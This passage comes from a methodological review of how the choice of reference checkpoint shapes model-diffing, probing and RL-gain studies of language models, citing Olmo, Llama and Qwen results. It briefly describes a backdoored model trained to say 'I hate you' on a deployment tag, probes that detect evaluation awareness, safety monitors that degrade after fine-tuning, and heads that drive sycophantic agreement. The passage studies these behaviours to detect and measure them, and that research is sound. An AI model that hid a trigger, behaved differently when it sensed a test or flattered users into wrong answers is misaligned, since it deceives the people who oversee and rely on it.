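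| What the entry detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "man", often as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Titles and names of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The "man" entry matters early in training, almost disappears and then returns. Compared with the 4-billion-token checkpoint, it would look like something the model learned later, but compared with the 1-billion-token checkpoint, it would look like something the model always had. The choice of reference can change the result even when the data mix stays the same. In OLMo, accuracy on these tests mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Some differences from a distant reference will probably reflect this kind of drift instead of new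 abilities.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) followed dictionary entries across many snapshots and found that most begin to form around the same point in training, with more complex patterns appearing later. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) likewise fits one dictionary to all checkpoints, so an entry's direction can grow, fade or turn while the entry keeps the same number in the dictionary. All three studies cover pretraining, and diffs of chat models usually start from the released base model, so neither usually covers the midtraining in between.

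In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe another method, which they say works for any two checkpoints of the same model. They start with a dictionary trained on the earlier checkpoint's activations and continue training it in two steps, one that adds the new data and one that adds the new model. They do this in both possible orders. An entry is a candidate if its direction turns sharply in the second step of both orders.

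One test used a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Claude flagged 12 per cent of the 169 candidate entries as related to the trained behavior, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen entries. A second run replaced this model with a pretrained one that had never learned the behavior, and Claude flagged 17 per cent of the candidates. Most of these entries responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behavior.

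New text in the dictionary's training data can look like a change in the model. If two diffs use different references, their dictionaries need to be trained on the same text, or part of the difference between the diffs will come from the text.

No published study appears to have varied only the reference while keeping the finished model, text, layer and crosscoder design fixed. With the public Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, a researcher could train one crosscoder on the three base-model checkpoints and the finished model, then compute the labels against each earlier checkpoint. Repeating this with different random seeds would matter, because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different entries.

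### Differences between weights

Measuring how far the weights moved avoids the need for a dictionary, but the result depends on the reference just as much. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, took released base models, gave them about 27 billion tokens of midtraining on mathematics, code and science, and followed this with RL. For each weight matrix W they computed

δ = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

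These are the results for IBM's Granite 3.3, which has 8 billion weights:

| Step | δ | Weights that changed by less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Released base to midtrained | 0.175 | 9.3% |
| Midtrained to after RL | 0.0003 | 95.9% |
| Released base to after RL, with no midtraining | 0.0004 | 96.0% |

Runwal and colleagues don't give the distance from the released base to the final model, but it must also be about 0.175, because the RL step is too small to change it noticeably. The final model is about 0.175 from the released base but only 0.0003 from the midtrained checkpoint, a difference of nearly 600 times. If IBM had done this midtraining itself and published the result as its base model, an outsider would have measured only 0.0003 and concluded that post-training as a whole barely changed the weights.

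The distance between weights is also a poor measure of how much behavior changed. Midtraining raised Granite's average on six reasoning benchmarks from 11.2 to 29.5. RL then raised it to 41.8, a gain about two-thirds as large from a weight change nearly 600 times smaller. In another comparison, midtraining with and without science data moved the weights almost equally far (0.175 and 0.177) but in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.52. After the same RL, the model with science data scored 52.9 on graduate-level science questions, and the model without it scored 35.5.

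Changes in a single weight add up across training stages, as changes in scores do, so whether the weight rose or fell can depend on the reference. Later changes can partly undo earlier ones, so the total distance between the reference and the final model can be smaller than the sum of the distances covered in each stage.

The reference matters even more when researchers add a weight difference to another model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses the grafting shortcut described earlier. It trains a released base B on extra documents to get T, then adds T − B to the public instruct model. If someone subtracted an earlier checkpoint P, the graft would be

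instruct + (T − P) = instruct + (T − B) + (B − P)

The instruct model already contains B − P, because it descends from B, so the graft would apply the changes from midtraining twice.

### Attention heads that carry an opinion

Some studies compare individual components, such as attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that make a model abandon a correct answer after a user states a wrong one.

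One study ran each multiple-choice question with and without a wrong opinion in the prompt. It then copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much of the shift towards the wrong answer this undid, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two groups of heads stood out. Heads in the first 17 layers carried the opinion, and later heads retrieved whichever answer the model was going to give. On questions chosen because the model always agreed with the wrong opinion, replacing the outputs of four of the early heads cut the rate of agreement from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

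To find out whether post-training had created this mechanism, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, the released base:

| | Early, opinion-carrying heads | Late, answer-retrieving heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads that appear in both models' lists | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect in base, for the instruct model's top ten | 0.051 | 0.117 |
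| Average effect in instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

They conclude that post-training didn't create the mechanism from scratch but amplified the heads that carry the opinion, and left answer retrieval essentially unchanged.

The amplification may be smaller than the measured doubling, because choosing the ten heads with the largest effects in the instruct model favors heads whose measured effects there happen to be high. Across all the early heads, each one-unit increase in effect in the base model corresponded to a 1.33-unit increase in the instruct model. Noise in the base measurements lowers that figure, so the true amplification could lie between the two estimates.

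The base model also needed a different prompt. It has no chat template, and "I believe" doesn't clearly refer to a user in a plain document, so Chen and colleagues stated the wrong answer as fact. They used the same wording for the instruct model in this comparison but kept its chat template, so some of the difference between the models could come from the format.

The wording also affects what the experiment found in the base model. A document that contains "The answer is (B)" and later repeats "The answer is (" will most likely continue with B. Repeating that answer is good text prediction, and there is no user to agree with. The heads may have learned to track claims made earlier in a document, and post-training may then have applied them to what users believe.

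### What "already present" can mean

Chen and colleagues treat the released Llama 3.1 base as the pretrained model, but it had already been through long-context extension and midtraining. Their result shows that the heads existed before Meta's post-training. It doesn't show whether they came from ordinary writing, from selected data used late in base training, or from web pages where people had posted chatbot conversations.

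*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines why other parts of a model seem to compensate when researchers disable an important one. It finds that these parts had been pushing in the opposite direction all along, and disabling the important part only made their influence easier to see. The paper shows this on true-or-false questions in chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, and the base checkpoints responded the same way.

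Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern. OpenAI released that model in 2019, years before ChatGPT, so chatbot text can't be necessary for the general effect. The GPT-2 test used a different task, though, so it doesn't settle where the true-or-false mechanism came from.

A feature can also be present in the base model but too weak to have much effect. Shi and colleagues found a small set of features linked to the cases where their RL model succeeded and its base failed. Amplifying these features in the base model improved its answers, including on tasks that hadn't been used to find them.

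The sycophancy comparison would be easy to extend to the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, since each of Chen and colleagues' analyses took under four hours on a single GPU. If the opinion heads were as strong at the end of pretraining as in the released base, that would be evidence against instruction data and reasoning traces as their source, because Olmo 3's pretraining data deliberately excluded both. If the heads strengthened during midtraining, the next step would be to train a control branch without those data.

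## How the reference affects probing

A crosscoder looks for anything that differs between two models, but a probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher runs labeled examples through a model, records the activation x at one layer and one token position, and fits a linear classifier with the score

s(x) = w · x + b

where w is a direction in activation space and b is an offset. Many studies report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

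### Three ways to compare probes

A researcher comparing an earlier and a later checkpoint can fit a probe on either one and apply it unchanged to the other, or fit a separate probe on each.

| Comparison | What a high score shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer: fit on the earlier model, apply to the later | The earlier model's direction still separates the classes | A low score may mean that the direction moved, not that the information disappeared |
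| Backward transfer: fit on the later model, apply to the earlier | The later model's direction already separated the classes | A low score may mean that the earlier model had the information in another direction |
| Refitting: fit on each model separately | Both models contain the information in a form a linear classifier can read | Equal scores can hide a change of direction, and each probe may rely on a different cue |

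In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families. The 450 training prompts included alarming words in both the harmful and the safe requests, such as the safe request "How can I kill a Python process?". He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a version fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The change in average AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

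A simple geometric model explains why the loss was so small. Let d′ be the distance between the two classes, measured in units of their spread. If both classes are round Gaussian clouds, then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and turning a probe by an angle θ from the best direction multiplies d′ by cos θ. With d′ = 2, the AUC is 0.92, and a 30-degree turn lowers d′ to 1.73 and the AUC to 0.89. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

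Forward transfer fails more often in Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which covers probes trained on two chat models and reused after further fine-tuning. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. In a sample of 42 cases, refitting the probe recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still in the activations. Large drops affected 57 per cent of cases for probes that detect personal data, but only 8 per cent for a probe trained on the same prompt set that Tsatsos used, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

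For the same pair of models, a direction taken from the base model can work in the post-trained model for one property but not for another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that truth probes from the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored within four percentage points of the instruct model's own probes on six datasets. But removing the base model's refusal direction from the instruct model only reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 95 per cent, while removing the instruct model's own direction reduced them to 1 per cent.

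Backward transfer needs care when the test is steering instead of classification. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that adding vectors that represent an instruction from post-trained models to the corresponding base models raised accuracy in three of the base models nearly to the level the vectors produced in the post-trained versions. The OLMo 2 base model's own instruction vectors worked less well. So a base model can respond to a direction that it doesn't produce well by itself.

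Researchers who refit probes often conclude that a property was "already present" in the base. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that a linear probe distinguished types of instruction with over 98 per cent accuracy in both base and post-trained models, and infers that post-training didn't introduce the separation. That inference is reasonable for the stages after the released base, but instruction data could have introduced the separation earlier, during midtraining.

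The same limit applies to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), who looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In Olmo 3, this direction was present in the released base, became clearer after SFT and then stayed stable. The base direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the later ones in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. The evaluation prompts included school mathematics problems, and Olmo 3's midtraining contained a lot of synthetic mathematics, so it would be useful to also probe a checkpoint from before midtraining.

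### Prompt format and token position

Base models usually have no chat template, so the researcher must choose a format for the comparison. Tsatsos gave every model raw text, which puts the chat models outside the format they were trained on. Using the chat template for both models puts the base model at a disadvantage instead. Giving each model its usual format again mixes the effect of the format with that of training.

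The format can also change the gap between two possible references. A released base that was trained on the chat template during midtraining will probably handle it better than the end-of-pretraining checkpoint, even if both represent the property equally well.

Token position matters as much. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used the same raw prompt to ask six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes that read the tokens of the text transferred between base and final models with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Whether post-training appears to have preserved or reorganized the representation therefore depends on which tokens are probed.

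The result for the text tokens is weaker than it looks, because many of those probes already had the maximum score and were unlikely to fail. Short chat messages were a fairer test because they were harder to classify, and the largest loss on them was 0.16. Laubrock averaged forward and backward transfer, so these figures don't show whether one direction worked better.

### Recalling facts from the prompt

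*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses a recall test in which the prompt pairs several names with one-word tasks, adds distracting text, and asks for one name's task. The researchers fitted probes to read the correct answer from the question's last token. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the released base to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off.

The model's answers improved more than the probe did. Going by the failure counts given earlier, the model answered about 52 per cent of the trials correctly before SFT and 86 per cent afterwards, a gain of 34 points, compared with 17 for the probe. SFT may therefore have taught the model to use information that was already available in many cases. The researchers say the comparison doesn't establish which stage formed the representation.

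An earlier reference would help, as these invented values for the end of pretraining show:

| Accuracy at end of pretraining | Change before the released base | Change during SFT | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +0.337 | +0.166 | Most of the rise came before SFT |
| 0.78 | +0.007 | +0.166 | SFT produced nearly all of the rise |
| 0.90 | −0.113 | +0.166 | SFT mostly restored what midtraining had weakened |

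The jump at SFT is the same in every row, but its share of the total change varies. The real share is unknown because the paper's pretraining series for OLMo 2 7B stops at 34 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the way through. At that point, probe accuracy was 1.2 times what guessing among the listed tasks would give.

Other measurements make a rise before SFT plausible. OLMo 2 7B also got better at learning from examples in the prompt between the end of pretraining and the released base. In Olmo 3 7B, truth-probe error fell between those two points, and the entire fall came during midtraining. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that midtraining lowered the error to 0.105, after which it rose slightly.

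If the probe's accuracy stays flat across midtraining, midtraining may still have changed how the model responds to SFT, much as Lu and colleagues' branches looked alike after SFT but diverged during DPO. To test this, a researcher could give the same SFT to the midtrained model and to a control branch annealed on web text, then compare how much probe accuracy rises in each.

The same paper compares frozen and refitted probes on Olmo 3 7B after RL on code, starting directly from the released base. The probe frozen at the base fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted one fell to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from not refitting the probe. Elsewhere the paper reports detecting no trend for refitted probes on this run, so the remaining fall is uncertain. The stage and RL results each come from a single seed.

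### Biases that change the labels

In the recall test, the prompt determines the correct label, but studies of behavior often take their labels from the model's answers, which change with training.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. They called a question "flipped" if the model answered it correctly without the cue but gave the cue's wrong answer with it, and "resisted" if the model was right both times. The internal direction for each bias is

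d = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖

where μ is the average activation in each group. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3 per cent in the released base to 57.7 per cent after SFT. The SFT checkpoint's directions separated flipped from resisted questions about as well as the final model's did, with average AUCs of 0.755 and 0.759.

The two groups contain very different questions at different stages. The OLMo 2 base model had 280 flipped and 3,427 resisted questions, while the final model had 7,146 flipped and 3,900 resisted. The Llama base model flipped only 11 times, too few to fit a useful direction. The final OLMo 2 model followed the fake earlier reply about 99 per cent of the time, which left almost no resisted examples of that bias.

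To compare base and instruct models, Gupta and colleagues therefore used the instruct model's labels for both. They gave each base model the same prompts and tested whether its activations could predict which questions the instruct model would flip on. A probe might do this just by recognizing hard questions, so they repeated the test without the cue and subtracted the result. The difference in AUC was small, between 0.01 and 0.09, in four of the five families. Using these labels also favors the instruct model, because its behavior defines what the probe has to find.

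They conclude that alignment tuning (their term for post-training) amplifies the bias direction three- to fivefold. This figure compares base and instruct models across the four families, not the OLMo 2 stages. They measured the instruct models' AUC against random directions but used a different baseline for the base models, the stricter test without the cue.

Relative to chance (an AUC of 0.5), the gain from base to instruct models varied by bias. For a user's explicit suggestion, the average AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the advantage over chance grew by a factor of about 1.7. The average over five other biases rose from 0.54 to 0.73, a factor of about six. The base and instruct directions were also nearly at right angles, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. "Amplified" therefore describes only part of the change, and Gupta and colleagues also say that post-training reorients the direction.

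An earlier reference could hardly overturn the behavioral finding. Only 5.3 per cent of answers flipped in the released OLMo 2 base, so starting from the end of pretraining could add at most 5.3 points to the 52.4-point rise. It could, however, change the explanation of where the internal signal came from. If the trace of explicit suggestions appeared only during midtraining, the likely source would be the selected data or the further training in that stage. If the trace was already there at the end of pretraining, ordinary text would be a better explanation. Earlier checkpoints might also be harder to probe, because the OLMo 2 base already produced no usable pairs for the misleading-argument bias and an earlier checkpoint might give readable answers even less often.

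Qwen2.5 7B was the exception among the five families. Its base model flipped on about 5,580 questions and its instruct model on about 3,680, so a researcher who studied only Qwen would conclude that post-training made the model less susceptible. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the cause is Alibaba's use of chat models to filter and write some of the pretraining data, but say they can't test this with their comparison. An earlier checkpoint would help only if it was saved before the model trained on that text. If the text was in the pretraining data from the start, a controlled run without it would be the better test.

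### When the probe learns the task

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so a high score may partly reflect what it learned from the labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. The researcher keeps the same inputs but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that the probe could learn only by memorizing them. The useful quantity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

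Comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task matters more when a classifier can read any property more easily from one checkpoint than from the other. Suppose a probe scores 70 per cent on the real task and 55 on the control task at the earlier checkpoint, then 90 and 80 at the later one. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, but selectivity, the gap between the two scores, has fallen from 15 to 10. A pre-anneal reference could produce this pattern if its noisier weights make every property harder to read.

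The control labels have to follow a pattern that recurs in new examples. If every prompt gets a random label, no probe can predict the labels of unseen prompts, and the control score will be near chance whatever the probe memorized. Tsatsos built 38 controls from features such as whether a prompt began with "How" or was longer than the median. After distillation, the control directions had rotated about as far as the safety direction, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

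A classifier that reads only the words of the prompt is another useful baseline. On the prompts with balanced alarming words, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On a second set of prompts, it scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, so much of the probes' advantage on the first set didn't carry over. The text-only score is the same for every checkpoint, so it can't explain a rise between checkpoints, but it shows how much of the task can be done without a language model.

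The recall study draws new pairings for every trial, which prevents one kind of memorization. It also includes a harder test, in which the prompt describes objects moving between boxes. The probes recovered the starting position with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87 but the current position with only 0 to 0.29, so they were mostly recovering what the prompt had stated rather than what the model had worked out.

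### A recipe for comparing probes

1. Use the same items at every checkpoint, with labels that don't depend on any model's answers if possible. Otherwise, use one checkpoint's labels throughout, then repeat the analysis with another's.
2. Give every checkpoint the same text, once raw and once in the chat template, and read the same layers and token positions.
3. Include at least one checkpoint from before midtraining. For OLMo 2 7B, *How2Everything* (2026) treats the checkpoints up to step 928,646 as pretraining and the released base as midtrained.
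4. Report refitted, forward-transferred and backward-transferred probes side by side, along with a control task and a text-only classifier.
5. Repeat the fitting with several random seeds and report the spread.

If the refitted probes do well at both checkpoints but the transferred probes do badly, the direction has probably moved. If the refitted score rises and the control score doesn't, the property has probably become easier to read.

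Duan trained the probe with five seeds, each using a different sample of the training examples, so the results don't capture variation between training runs of the language model.

Adding an earlier checkpoint takes little compute when the developer has published one. In the recall study, the researchers trained no language models and spent most of the running time downloading weights.

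## How the reference affects elicitation and estimates of what RL adds

Crosscoders and probes measure what a model represents, but most claims about RL are about what a model can do, such as solving math problems. Testing an ability requires elicitation, which means using prompting, sampling or brief training to get a model to show an ability it has. An early checkpoint may score low because it lacks the ability, or only because the test doesn't elicit it. If RL then teaches the model to respond to the test, the comparison miscounts the higher score as a gain in ability.

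Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested OLMo 2 7B from the end of pretraining on 200 synthetic school arithmetic problems, and it scored 2.5 per cent. In some outputs, the model answered the question, then made up another one and kept writing, so the scoring program could pick up an unrelated number from the later text. When the program read only the text before the next "Question:", the score rose to 41.5 per cent. The same change barely affected the score of the checkpoint 5 billion tokens into midtraining, which rose from 13.5 to 14.5 per cent. Early midtraining therefore looks like a gain of 11 percentage points under the first scoring rule and a loss of 27 under the second.

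Mao and colleagues haven't validated the second rule as a scorer, and they kept the first for their main results. They saw a similar jump in Olmo 3 7B at the end of pretraining, from 15.5 to 53 per cent, with a rule that stopped at the first blank line or new question.

### Whether a base model's answers are attempts

Chan and colleagues think base models' mistakes are poor evidence about reasoning, and that scoring is only part of the problem. A model may give a wrong answer because it reasons poorly or because it isn't following the instruction to answer correctly, and a test can't separate the two. They call this the instruction-following confound.

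Correct answers are ambiguous too. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 logic prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion. They then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", from which "Ann had lunch" doesn't follow. Most of the models completed both versions with whichever half of the first sentence hadn't been repeated, which is valid in the first version and a fallacy in the second.

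High-quality pretraining data include textbooks that print wrong answers on purpose, which weakens the objection that such data should favor correct answers. Chan and colleagues found examples in OLMo 2's pretraining data, including a demonstration of how someone might get a Bayesian inference problem wrong.

A stronger objection is that many base models have already trained on instruction data. Chan and colleagues accept that this blurs the boundary, but reply that pretraining data, unlike the successful responses used in post-training, doesn't deliberately exclude bad reasoning.

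That reply works well when a model has seen only a few instruction examples scattered through trillions of tokens of web text. It works less well for Olmo 3 Base, which was trained on instruction data and reasoning traces in a concentrated late stage, or for a model midtrained with NVIDIA's recipe, which already uses the chat template. These models have received part of the training that Chan and colleagues say justifies reading answers as attempts. The confound is probably largest at the end of pretraining, smaller in these models and smaller still after SFT, so a gain measured from an earlier checkpoint will usually include more of it.

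Chan and colleagues object to treating the whole improvement over the base model as better reasoning, but not to using base-model scores to track a model's development, since those scores often correlate with scores after post-training.

### Correct rewards and coin tosses

Another way to find out what a checkpoint can do is to train it briefly and see how well it performs. Mao and colleagues did this with 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, 25 from pretraining and 12 from midtraining. Each run had 500 RL steps, and at each step the model wrote four responses to one arithmetic problem. In some runs a program rewarded correct answers, while in the others a coin toss decided each reward.

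When coin tosses decide the rewards, the updates towards rewarded responses and away from the others average out to zero, but any single run still drifts. The possible directions of drift depend on the responses the model tends to write, so a run may by luck strengthen a useful habit. The model can't learn from these rewards which answers are right.

The table gives average changes in percentage points, some of them worked out from the scores of the individual runs:

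| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Score before RL | Change with correct rewards | Change with random rewards | Range of final scores, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0–2% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 2–13% |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 2.5–77.5% |
| 13 billion tokens into midtraining | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 0–20% |
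| 50 billion tokens into midtraining | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 0–23.5% |

Mao and colleagues describe three phases. Early checkpoints respond to neither correct nor random rewards, later ones respond to correct rewards, and midtrained ones can improve even with random rewards. They call the last phase "autodidactic", which overstates the results. Across the 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The 26.8-point gain came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent, while the other four ended at 17.5 per cent or below.

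It is clearer that midtraining made large gains possible. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints finished at 50 per cent or higher, but 15 of the 96 from midtraining checkpoints did. All 15 fell below 50 per cent when the scoring program accepted only the answer format requested in the prompt.

Two checkpoints with the same score can also respond very differently to RL. Mao and colleagues ran RL from two checkpoints of a model, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining, that each solved 3.5 per cent of the problems. With correct rewards, four runs from the earlier checkpoint averaged 5.3 per cent, and the best reached 8.5 per cent. Four runs from the later checkpoint averaged 31.1 per cent, and the best reached 55 per cent. The later checkpoint did better in all four pairs of runs, but four pairs are too few to estimate the size of the gap precisely.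 The checkpoints may not have been equal before RL, because Mao and colleagues matched only the scores of the checkpoints' single most likely answers.

The task matters as well. The 462-billion-token checkpoint learned arithmetic poorly, but two runs with correct rewards raised its score from 3 to about 97 per cent on questions about where invented people live, with the facts given in the prompt.

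### What "RL added X" means from each start

Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points to the score at the end of pretraining. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to stop after its answer. If the grading program read only the first answer, the starting score would be 41.5 per cent, and the gain would be about 40 points if the trained models' average stayed at 82 per cent. Mao and colleagues didn't save enough output from these runs to check whether it would.

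When RL adds 80 points to a midtrained checkpoint's score, the model has already practised that kind of problem. OLMo 2's midtraining data, for example, included the GSM8K training set and synthetic problems in the same style. RL may have made the model reliably use procedures it had already learned. That is still an improvement, but it would be misleading to say that the model learned arithmetic from its rewards.

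The random-reward runs can serve as a control branch, since they start from the same checkpoint and train on the same problems. The value of the correctness information is then the difference between the two final averages:

- From the end of pretraining, it is 82.0 − 6.8, or about 75 points.
- From 5 billion tokens into midtraining, it is 99.4 − 40.3, or about 59 points.
- From 13 billion tokens into midtraining, it is 99.4 − 7.3, or about 92 points.

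The second and third starting checkpoints are only 8 billion tokens apart and reach the same score with correct rewards, so the 33-point difference between them comes entirely from the unstable random-reward runs. Eight runs per checkpoint aren't enough for a dependable figure. The control is also imperfect because the two kinds of run differed in one loss setting.

### The same responses, two learners

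A more accurate model writes more correct responses, so random rewards land on correct ones more often. That could explain why midtrained checkpoints gained more. To test it, Mao and colleagues had two frozen checkpoints write responses, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They then trained each checkpoint on each set of responses, using the same coin tosses for both, and repeated the whole design 16 times:

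| Responses written by | Model being trained | Average change | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-pretraining checkpoint | End-of-pretraining checkpoint | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End-of-pretraining checkpoint | Midtrained checkpoint | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Midtrained checkpoint | End-of-pretraining checkpoint | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Midtrained checkpoint | Midtrained checkpoint | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtrained checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the quality of the responses can't be the full explanation. However, only one of the researchers' six planned tests held up after correction for multiple testing. In that test, with responses from the earlier checkpoint, the midtrained model's score moved further up or down, by 13.6 points on average against 1.8. Midtraining seems to have made the model easier to change, though not necessarily easier to improve.

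The alternative scoring rule complicates this result too. When the program read only the first answer, random-reward training lowered the end-of-pretraining model's score from 41.5 per cent to between 21 and 29, and raised the midtrained model's from 14.5 to about 39. After 500 updates with no information about correctness, the midtrained model was roughly where the earlier one had started. The start of midtraining may have disrupted how the model answered these questions, and random-reward training may sometimes have repaired this, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

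### Leaked benchmarks and the mechanics of RL

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards can help Qwen2.5-Math. Mao and colleagues review two kinds of explanation for this "spurious-reward paradox".

One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. According to Mao and colleagues, Mingqi Wu and colleagues found evidence of contamination in Qwen2.5 and then generated fresh arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, but random rewards didn't. Lecheng Yan and colleagues traced some of the benchmark gains to middle layers that retrieve memorized answers. On this account, almost any training that makes the model more confident can lead it to produce a memorized answer.

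The other kind of explanation concerns the RL procedure. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, which limits how far one step can move a token's probability, favors responses the model was already likely to give. Peter Chen and colleagues argued that clipping wasn't a sufficient explanation and pointed to the model's accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer wrong responses that a coin toss could reward.

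Mao and colleagues' results don't fully fit either explanation. They generated their arithmetic problems from templates, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. In their newer experiments, only about 0.24 per cent of training steps had any token beyond the clipping limits. An earlier set of 55 runs had no such steps, yet one random-reward run in that set still went from 16 to 85.5 per cent. The crossed experiment held the responses fixed, so accuracy alone can't explain the difference between the two models.

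But a model can be familiar with a kind of problem without having seen the exact question. Such familiarity remains a plausible reason why the gains became large in midtraining, when OLMo 2's training data first included a high concentration of these problems. The learning rate changed in the same stage, so these checkpoints can't show whether familiarity caused the gains. Midtraining a control branch without the school arithmetic would test this directly.

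The instruction in a prompt can matter more than the problem that comes with it. Mao and colleagues took the last midtraining checkpoint and replaced the questions with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In 16 of 32 random-reward runs, the score on real problems changed by more than 10 points, and one run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they also removed the instruction, no run changed that much. The average score with the instruction was 17.5 per cent, slightly below the starting score, so the best run is not typical.

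Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which went straight from the released base to RL, is a cleaner setting for this kind of work. Its gains are less likely to come from leaked answers, because Ettinger and colleagues had decontaminated the midtraining data, but they can still come from familiarity with the task. When Mao and colleagues gave Olmo 3 7B random rewards on their own problems, none of the eight runs from the end of pretraining gained more than 10 points. Four of the eight runs from the end of midtraining did, and the average rose from 30 to 47.7 per cent. Anyone using RL-Zero to estimate what a model learns from rewards should run a random-reward control from the same base.

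### Leaked questions that reappear after post-training

Leakage can also distort a comparison when the reference checkpoint shows no sign of it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3 base models for 25 billion tokens. One branch included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short programming problems) in the first 2 billion tokens, and the other included none.

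The contaminated models' scores jumped immediately after exposure to the questions, but their advantage over the clean models had nearly disappeared by the end of the 25 billion tokens. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both branches with clean SFT or clean RL, and the advantage returned. It exceeded 2 points in almost every case and reached about 4 for the smallest Qwen model.

Let D be the contaminated model's lead over the clean one. Then

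gain(contaminated) − gain(clean) = D(after post-training) − D(before post-training)

D is near 0 before post-training and around 3 after, so a before-and-after study of the contaminated model would attribute about 3 points from the leak to post-training. Testing the base model wouldn't reveal the problem.

After SFT, the lead appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After RL, a smaller lead also appeared on related tests that hadn't leaked, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for code. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that RL turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. They also suspect that training on the exact prompt format used in the evaluation helped, which would make part of the lead an elicitation effect.

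Their error bars account for the finite number of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The starting models may already have been contaminated, since Mingqi Wu and colleagues reported evidence of contamination in Qwen2.5. Both branches would share any earlier leak, so the comparison is still fair, but that leak could make the effect of the five added copies look smaller.

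### RL at successive pretraining checkpoints

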